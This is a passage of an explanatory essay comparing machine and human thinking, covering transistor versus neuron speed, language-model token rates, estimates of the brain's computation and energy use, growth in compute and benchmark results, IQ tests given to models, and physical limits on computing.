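In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares turn the difference in switching rates into a speed of thought. They take a transistor that switches a billion times a second, and suppose that the work of one neural spike (a neuron's electrical pulse) takes 1,000 switches, one after another. They put the fastest neurons at 100 spikes a second, so

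speed relative to a person = 1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

At that speed a machine would get through a year of human thinking in 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider 1,000 switches per spike a generous allowance, enough for a spike whose strength changes 999 times on its way, with each change depending on the one before. They leave out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. Nobody knows how many switches in a row that would take, though they would be surprised if it were well over a thousand. Even a large error here would not change the conclusion, since a machine that needed 100,000 switches per spike would still be 100 times faster than a person.

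A bigger difficulty is that the calculation assumes every neuron has its own circuits, all working at once. At 300 transistors per neuron, recording the state of 86 billion neurons would take 26 trillion transistors, before adding any for the connections between them. Nobody could design those connections today, because nobody knows the rules they should follow. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people must first work out how to make computers do the right computations. Their figure is an estimate of how fast transistors could carry out successive steps, not of what those steps should be.

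### Why present models are slower

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, run on a different kind of hardware. A chip has far fewer arithmetic circuits than a model has parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so it has to keep fetching parameters from memory.

Ma and Patterson explain why this slows the writing of text. A model first processes a question, and it can handle all the tokens (words or pieces of words) at the same time, which keeps the chip busy with arithmetic. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip reads the parameters again and does only a little arithmetic with each, so its processors are idle much of the time.

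DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese model, is a good example. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and writes 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. If each parameter takes up one byte, then a single answer requires

49 gigabytes × 78.1 = 3,800 gigabytes a second

NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip, can read at most 3,350 gigabytes a second from its memory. In practice it reads much less when it serves one user. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements with much smaller models, in which the H100 reached only 27 percent of its maximum. NVIDIA's cheaper L4 reached 81 percent of its own maximum of 300 gigabytes a second. The H100's maximum is eleven times the L4's, but it read less than four times as much per second. Operators compensate by spreading a model over many chips and answering several users at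 once, so that each reading of the parameters serves more than one answer.

At 78.1 tokens a second, each token takes about 13 milliseconds. A transistor could switch 13 million times in that interval, whereas a fast neuron would fire once. Memory has also fallen further behind arithmetic. Ma and Patterson report that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of their memory rose only 17-fold.

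Some companies avoid much of the delay by putting memory on the same piece of silicon as the processors. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate for this purpose. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* describes speeds that chips with separate memory cannot reach. But on-chip memory holds much less, and Ma and Patterson note that Cerebras and its rival Groq both had to add external memory as models grew.

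### Measured speed beside reading and speaking

A token averages about three-quarters of an English word. The human bit rates in the earlier section on the brain can be converted into words at about 5 bits a word. Speech at 13 bits a second is then 2.6 words a second, and reading at 28 to 45 bits a second is 6 to 9 words a second.

| | Words a second | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 2.6 | 1 |
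| Reading | 6–9 | 2–3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 39 | 15 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maximum effort | 59 | 23 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 560 | up to 220 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 740 | 280 times |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 come from *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The third figure comes from OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), which announced a service on Cerebras hardware that writes up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that both numbers are maximums and do not measure how long a user waits before the answer starts. The last figure, from VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a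 trillion parameter AI model*, is for a Chinese model with a trillion parameters.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the wait for an answer can be long. GPT-6 Astra took 214 seconds to begin its answer at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At 52 tokens a second, the model could write about 8,300 words of reasoning in that time, which a person would need 53 minutes to say aloud.

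Present models therefore produce words roughly 15 to 280 times as fast as a speaker, well short of 10,000 times. Yudkowsky and Soares were estimating what transistors allow, not what language models achieve, so this does not refute them. But it does show that forecasts of the speed of machine thought based on switching rates alone are wrong by a large factor for current machines. Words per second is also a poor measure of thinking. A mathematician may see in a moment that an approach will fail, while a model writes several pages to reach the same conclusion.

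### How much computation the brain does

Speed matters only if the machine can do enough work each second. Computer scientists count that work in floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the best-known attempt to express the brain's work in this unit. Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

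Carlsmith gives most weight to a count of signals between neurons. A shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), sets out the arithmetic. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second:

operations a second = synapses × firing rate × operations per signal

The synapses together pass on 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. A simple model needs about one operation to compute a signal's effect on the receiving neuron, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The firing rates are lower than those in some other estimates. At 7 pulses a second, the average Hofman cites for the cortex, the top of the range would rise to 7 × 10¹⁷.

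Another of Carlsmith's methods estimates how much computation the retina does and scales that up to the whole brain. The retina, at the back of the eye, does the first stage of visual processing, which computers can partly imitate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or another measure, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain. But the retina does more than this. Neural networks that predict its signals more accurately use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain.

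Estimates differ so much mainly because researchers disagree about which events in the brain count as computation. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, show how far this choice alone can move the answer. They get a few times 10¹² operations a second if they count only the information in neurons' pulses. A firing synapse also releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, the chemical that carries the signal across, and if each of those counts as an operation the total is

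10¹¹ neurons × 10 pulses × 10³ synapses × 10⁴ molecules = 10¹⁹ a second

| What the estimate counts | Operations a second |
|---|---|
| Information in neurons' pulses (Lloyd and Reilly) | A few times 10¹² |
| Simple models of neurons and synapses (Carlsmith) | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Firings of neurons or synapses (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10¹⁵–10¹⁸ |
| Retina models, scaled up (Carlsmith) | 10¹²–10²⁰ |
| Neurotransmitter molecules (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10¹⁹ |
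| A deep neural network for every neuron (Carlsmith) | 10²¹ |

Counting the molecules is questionable because thousands of them together deliver one signal. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do everything a brain does, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10 percent.

These calculations estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, and the minimum could be far lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when there is only one bridge to study. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a better design might use fewer.

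In 2020, a chip that could perform 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $10,000. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, so by 2026 the same money should buy about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Hardware for 10¹⁷ would cost about $1 million, and for 10²¹ about $10 billion. On most of these estimates, a large company can already afford enough hardware to match the computation of many brains.

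A brain-like machine would need memory and the right program as well as arithmetic. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had nowhere to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every step. A machine with enough hardware to run the right program would also still need that program, and producing it by training takes far more computation than running it once. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith describes needed about a billion times more computation to train than to classify a single picture.

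Language models add an odd piece of evidence. A model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, so one stream of text from DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes

2 × 49 billion × 78.1 = about 8 × 10¹² operations a second

This is slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and the machine writes more than 20 times as fast as people speak. Much of the brain's computation may go into seeing, moving and learning, which the model does not do while it writes. The brain may also do the same work less efficiently than a program could.

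### Energy

The brain runs on 20 watts. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the figure at about 10 watts, for 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and concludes that conventional digital computers would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance.

Most of a chip's energy goes into moving data. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, report that an arithmetic operation takes a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a 64-bit number from separate memory takes 1,300 to 2,600. At 3 picojoules each, Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second would draw 3 kilowatts, or 150 times the brain's power. If every operation needed its own fetch, at about 2,000 picojoules, the machine would draw 2 megawatts, as much as 100,000 brains. Real machines fall between these extremes because they use each number more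 than once. The energy figures are for an old generation of chips, and newer ones use less. The brain avoids much of this energy use by storing information in the same synapses that process it.

There is a good argument that neurons are close to the efficiency limit for their materials. According to Lloyd and Reilly, a neurotransmitter molecule binds to a receptor with an energy of about half an electronvolt. That is roughly 30 times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit of information at room temperature. Switching a transistor uses several thousand times that minimum. The bond could not be much weaker, because body heat would keep breaking it, just as heat opens loose ion channels in thin nerve fibres.

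However, a synapse uses about 10,000 of these molecules for one signal, so the signal takes about 80 times as much energy as switching a transistor. The brain's advantage therefore comes from how much each signal accomplishes and from neurons being silent most of the time, not from low-energy signals. Engineers could copy some of this. Genewein and colleagues concede that analog computation, which works with continuous quantities as neurons partly do, could in principle be more efficient than digital computation.

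A machine's energy use affects how many can run more than whether one can exist. A machine that needed 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs about $20 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, less than many professionals charge. But a million of them would need 200 gigawatts, and the world's data centres averaged 55 gigawatts in 2025, based on the 485 terawatt-hours that Patel and Singh report. That is as much power as 2.8 billion human brains use, or about a third of what all human brains use.

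### Advantages that are not about switching speed

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve. People have some version of nearly all of them, but in each case something prevents the human version from growing in the same way.

Input and output are the easiest to measure. GPT-6 Astra can take in a million tokens at once, or about 1,500 pages, which would take a person 23 to 35 hours to read. People can skim or divide documents among colleagues, but a better library doesn't speed up anyone's eyes or attention. Machines also slow down on long texts. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* measured the wait before a model's first word. For two GPT-5.6 models, each extra page added more delay than the last, while for two Claude models the wait grew almost in proportion to the text's length.

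Engineers can speed up a model with faster chips, or run many lines of reasoning in parallel. People get faster through practice, but a surgeon's practice doesn't speed up her reading of contracts. A group of people can also work in parallel, but its members then have to explain their results to one another.

A person's working memory holds about four items, and training can increase how much each item contains but not the number of items. Adding hardware can expand a model's working memory, but it is expensive. Patel and Singh calculate that LLaMA-3 70B, a model from Meta, would need 42.9 gigabytes to keep track of a text of 128,000 tokens, on top of 140 gigabytes for its parameters. At the same rate, a million tokens would take about 330 gigabytes per conversation.

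A program can also move to a better computer, possibly without stopping. A person can only write down what they know and teach it to someone younger. The rest of their knowledge lies in the connections of one brain. Nobody can read those connections out, and no other brain has a matching set to receive them. A program can therefore outlast the short-lived chip it runs on, whereas the death of a neuron can destroy part of a memory.

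The closest human counterparts to exact copies of an AI system are identical twins, but twins share their genes, not what they have learned, and each needs some twenty years of upbringing and education. A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original had learned. Its operators can also back it up, or pause it for a year and restart it where it stopped, which is impossible with a person. However, copies are less useful than the same number of people for checking one another's work, because they start with the same blind spots. If one misreads a clause in a contract, the others probably will too.

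The last advantage on the list is that copies of a model can share what they learn. During training, each copy can work on different examples and calculate how its parameters should change. The machines then average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one learns from examples it never saw. This requires the copies' parameters to correspond one to one. Brains differ in their wiring, so people have to teach one another instead. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's actions may not show why the person acted, so a machine that learns from it can draw the wrong conclusion about what caused the outcome.

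### Whether slow communication has benefits

Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces people to form general ideas rests on a ratio, which Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, calls the embodiment factor:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ rate of communication

A desktop computer of the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second and could send 10⁹ bits a second, so its factor, the ratio of the two, was 10. For people, Lawrence used 10¹⁸ operations a second, an estimate of what simulating a brain would require, and about 100 bits a second for talking or reading, which gives a factor of 10¹⁶. He compares the human mind to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres. Because people can communicate so little of what they compute, they have to decide what is worth saying, which requires a model of what the listener already knows.

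Lawrence illustrates this with a scene he heard from the screenwriter Beau Willimon. A woman whose mother has died after a serious illness is sitting in silence when her partner comes home. Without a word, the partner puts the kettle on for her favourite drink. The woman bursts into tears because she understands that her partner knows what has happened. The sound of the kettle carries almost no information, and the rest of the meaning comes from what each of them understands about the other.

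The contrast with people is much weaker for language models than for desktop computers. At 5 bits a word, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text carries about 290 bits a second, so its factor is 8 × 10¹² ÷ 290, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁰. With Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations a second and Lawrence's more exact 60 bits, the human factor is 1.7 × 10¹³. The model's factor is about 600 times smaller than a person's, whereas Lawrence found a gap of 10¹⁵ between people and desktop computers. A chatbot must also express the results of a large amount of computation in a few words. But it takes in text much faster than people do, and copies in training can exchange their parameter changes without using words. They therefore avoid the bottleneck when sharing what they learn, which is where Lawrence thinks it benefits people.

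Limited storage also pushes machines to find general patterns. Lloyd and Reilly put the training text of large language models at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters hold about 1.3 × 10¹³ bits, so a training set of that size would be 8 to 80 times larger than the parameters could store word for word. To predict the text well, such a model has to represent patterns that many passages share, however fast it can communicate.

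## Measured machine performance and its growth

Hardware calculations show how much computation a company can buy. Only tests can show how much ability the computation yields.

### How fast the inputs grow

Genewein and colleagues get their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors:

1.5 (hardware) × 2.5 (spending) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25

They round this down to 10. The hardware factor, the yearly rise in computation per dollar, is the most certain of the three because engineers have kept up roughly that pace for six decades. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade, but that trend depends on the budgets of a few large companies.

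The algorithms factor measures how quickly programmers learn to get the same result from less computation. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet set a record on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The computation needed to train a network to match that record has since fallen by about two-thirds each year.

The factor for language models is less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists estimates of 2.8-fold a year, from a halving of the required computation every 8 months; about fourfold, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and about threefold, from the prices of open models. These figures are similar, but the first concerns the computation needed to train a model and the last concerns the cost of running one. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold, which would double the overall rate to 22.5. In one study, the price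 customers pay for a fixed benchmark score fell 13-fold a year on average. Part of that fall comes from competition between sellers, so prices overstate the progress in algorithms.

The newest figures, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), support the hardware factor. Performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, but it hardly rose until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

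Epoch AI also estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. That growth includes improvements in hardware, so spending on chips must have grown only about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). The computation used to train the leading language models has grown faster, at 5-fold a year since 2020, with an error range of 4- to 6-fold by Epoch's estimate. Developers achieved this by using more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips.

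| | Growth in computation a year | With algorithms at 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware × spending (Genewein and colleagues) | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| All AI chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Leading training runs (Epoch AI) | 5 | 15 |

Tenfold a year is therefore a fair middle figure. The capacity to run models can also grow faster than computing capacity. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold.

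### Why growth in compute cannot be read as growth in IQ

Effective compute grows tenfold each year, and people's IQ scores once rose three points a decade, but the two rates can't be expressed as a ratio because they share no unit. The scales also differ in kind. Effective compute has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one company has ten times as much as another, whereas an IQ score is a rank among people.

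To predict growth in ability from growth in effective compute, a forecaster would have to know how much a tenfold increase in compute raises ability, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can give a definite answer. Each equal step in ability might need ten times as much computation as the last, so that ability would rise linearly while computation grew exponentially. Or ability might grow in proportion to computation.

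The shape of a graph of AI progress depends on the scale used to measure ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since September 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that ability. Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that a rise of about five points on this index has accompanied a doubling in the length of programming task that a model can complete. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or sevenfold growth in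 task length. The same progress is linear on the index and exponential in task length, so neither term describes the growth of machine intelligence itself.

### Paid work and long programming tasks

Some tests avoid part of this difficulty by comparing machines with people on the same job. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures the percentage of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported 2.5 percent for the best agent. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

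The agent's score is still below the professional level, because two equally skilled professionals doing the same project would each match or beat the other at least half the time. But the score rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, which is most of the way to 50 percent.

METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled programmers to do well-specified tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In essence the curve is

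chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵏ)

The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon will complete 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model usually finishes several times faster.

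Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the horizons of some well-known models:

| Model | Release | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with an error range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Denmark's conscription test has the same problem near its maximum score. In May 2026, METR added a stronger model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The human times for long tasks are also weak, because programmers were timed on only five of the 31 long tasks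 in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January, and the other lengths were estimates.

Lengthening the time horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 fell within this easier range. Later models progressed through a harder range in less time.

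METR has since tested models on longer and more open-ended tasks, with results presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. They scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. These designs had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

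### Performance in ordinary jobs

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and a definite test of success, which most jobs lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks the company's own researchers gave them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on work of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

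Naam compares such company data with the benchmarks at a stricter standard, an 80 percent success rate. Agents reached that rate on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly 6 and 9 hours.

Part of this gap arises because METR's programmers are new to each project. Someone who already knows the project can finish much sooner, so a "two-hour" benchmark task may be a short job for an employee. Naam cites an estimate that this could account for a factor of up to ten. Vague requests and broken tools also lower success rates in companies, and the OpenAI figure is already adjusted for them. The rest of the gap probably reflects work that a computer cannot grade. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch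 expects of an employee, though two have the highest scores on its capabilities index.

### A high ceiling and an uneven floor

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, and Claude was well ahead of him towards the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* (2026), Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

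In the same month, Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one attempt. The average for those five fell to 86 percent when a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

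The two results are compatible because one measures a model's best performance and the other its reliability. A research team needs only one correct proof, and a program can discard every failed attempt. A hospital that uses a model to read thousands of charts needs each reading to be reliable. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show its worst performance. The best models at their best surpass any person in parts of mathematics, but they are less dependable than an ordinary adult at some simple tasks.

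### How long machines take to cross the human range

If human intelligence were close to some general limit, machines should improve more slowly as they approached it. Eliezer Yudkowsky instead expected them to move quickly through the human range. All human brains are nearly alike compared with the brains of mice or chimpanzees, so he thought the distance between an average person and Einstein must be very small. Machines might then take decades to get from the level of a mouse to that of an average person, and pass Einstein almost immediately afterwards.

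Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, reports that Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually until AlphaGo. AI Impacts later estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to champion level in Go, but only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in recognising the objects in ImageNet's pictures.

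How long machines take to cross the range of human ability depends heavily on where that range begins. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an enormous head start. In September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Go programs took 19 years to get from the level of a child to that of a champion, but only about six months to cross the range of professionals.

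Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and he considered several reasons why Grace's histories did not fit it. Grace herself suggested that people carry different sets of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse without changing its design, so people could perform very differently with almost the same brain. This explains differences between people, but Alexander thought it did not explain why they would be large compared with the gap between people and mice.

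Human chess ability may vary widely even if brains differ little, because chess may use the brain inefficiently. Alexander imagines a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it is extremely slow. People who play chess badly may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, and the worst players may be nearly as bad as it is possible to be. Alexander objected to this explanation because self-driving cars in 2017 also seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers, although driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do.

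Another explanation is that a machine's average performance may stay in the human range for years because it is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars, for example, already had faster reflexes than any driver but coped badly with ice or with an animal on the road. Alexander found it surprising that the average would fall in the human range so often. The recent results make this explanation more plausible, since the same generation of models can prove a famous theorem and misread a simple picture.

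He also considered that the human range of intelligence might be immense. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That spread of 450 compares with a gap of 550 between the smallest of those brains and the largest chimpanzee brain, at 500. This is poor evidence about intelligence, because brain volume is only weakly related to test scores. But if the range is that wide, steadily improving machines would take a long time to cross it, even without any barrier at the human level.

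Recent systems have crossed large parts of the range quickly. In programming, the horizon grew from minutes to more than a working day in under three years. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind first reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Sixteen months later, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Inputs now grow much faster than they did in the chess era, so these short times do not prove that the human range is narrow. Computation per dollar, growing 1.5-fold a year, takes fifty years to increase about 640-million-fold, while effective compute, growing tenfold a year, increases that much in less than nine. This comparison is rough because it omits improvements in chess algorithms and in chess programmers' budgets, but it shows that machines can cross the human range in far fewer years and still need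 as much growth in resources.

Progress also shows no visible slowdown near the human level in tasks that a computer can check. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they had beaten the champions. Developers can train models on programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which lets the models try many solutions and rewards the correct ones. This method does not need a person who can already solve the problem, but it is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models are still worse than skilled people at much of that work, so it is too early to know whether their progress will slow when they reach the human level.

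The overall pace may even have increased. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic and found that the company's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. The investigators ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Employees' impressions are a poor guide to the pace of progress, since those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the index rose only about twice as fast. Lewis's objection also applies, because a rise of ten index points may not mean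 the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024.

### Intelligence tests given to AI models

Several people have given machines IQ tests. The journalist Maxim Lott's website, Tracking AI, tests chatbots on puzzles from Mensa Norway, a society for people with high IQs. The puzzles are geometric patterns, which Lott describes in words for models that work from text. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136, a score that about one person in 120 reaches. On a second set of puzzles that had never been on the internet, the same model scored 116, which one person in seven reaches.

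Models have improved a great deal since then, but this test can measure little of that improvement because its maximum score is 145.

Exposure during training is the most likely reason for the 20-point difference. Developers train models on a large share of the public internet, including discussions of popular tests and their answers. Practice raises children's scores on a repeated test, and a model's training data may contain the same puzzle hundreds of times. Some of the difference may instead come from the two sets' difficulty or how their scores convert to IQ. Using unpublished puzzles does not remove the problem of exposure. Matrix tests are supposed to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems, but a model has been trained on far more problems of this general type than any person in the norming sample has seen, so hardly any are unfamiliar to it.

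Describing the pictures in words also changes the test. A person taking Raven's matrices has to notice that a triangle has rotated or that a line has thickened. A written description names those features and leaves out the irrelevant ones, so a model given the description doesn't have to do part of what Kelly and colleagues found models worst at.

Models' skills are so uneven that an average score can be misleading. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave parts of the Wechsler adult test to the leading models of the time. Most models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on working memory and the 98th on verbal comprehension. Models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and the 10th percentile on perceptual reasoning. A model at the 99.5th, 98th and 5th percentiles on these three parts would score about 139, 131 and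 75, for an average of 115.

Mental abilities tend to correlate in people, so a person who averages 115 is probably somewhat above average on each part of the test and on many tasks outside it. The model's average doesn't support the same inference, because none of its scores on the parts is anywhere near 115. Predictions based on its average would be too low for a vocabulary task and much too high for a jigsaw puzzle.

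Psychologists would call this a failure of measurement invariance, which is common even between generations of people from the same country. With machines, the order of difficulty can also change. A person who solves the hardest items on a test nearly always solves the easy ones too, and publishers rely on this when they convert the number of correct answers into an IQ. Repeating a string of forty random digits is almost impossible for an untrained person and trivial for a language model, but the model may fail to describe a simple picture that a child can.

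The Epoch Capabilities Index scores AI models relative to one another, not to a human sample, so its scores aren't equivalent to IQs, though the two are sometimes compared. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave GPT-6 Astra the highest score so far, 166. That score doesn't imply the rarity of an IQ of 166, which fewer than one person in 100,000 would have. GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, so the model with the highest overall score isn't necessarily the best for a given job.

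## Theoretical and practical limits on machines

Machine performance could keep rising for years and still run into a limit. Some limits follow from physics or mathematics and apply to any thinker, including people. Others, such as the supply of electricity, depend on what the economy can provide.

### Limits set by physics

No signal travels faster than light. The clock in NVIDIA's H100 chip ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that light covers only 16 centimetres between ticks. In a computer as wide as the Earth, a signal from the far side would take at least 42 milliseconds, or 78 million ticks. The parts of such a machine would have to work mostly on their own and exchange results occasionally, much as people in an organisation do. The speed of light therefore limits how closely the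 parts of a large machine can work together, but the total amount of work they do can still grow.

Computation also produces heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature (300 kelvin) the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary calculations erase information too. An AND gate, a basic circuit on a chip, outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so nobody can tell from a 0 which input produced it. Losing that information releases heat.

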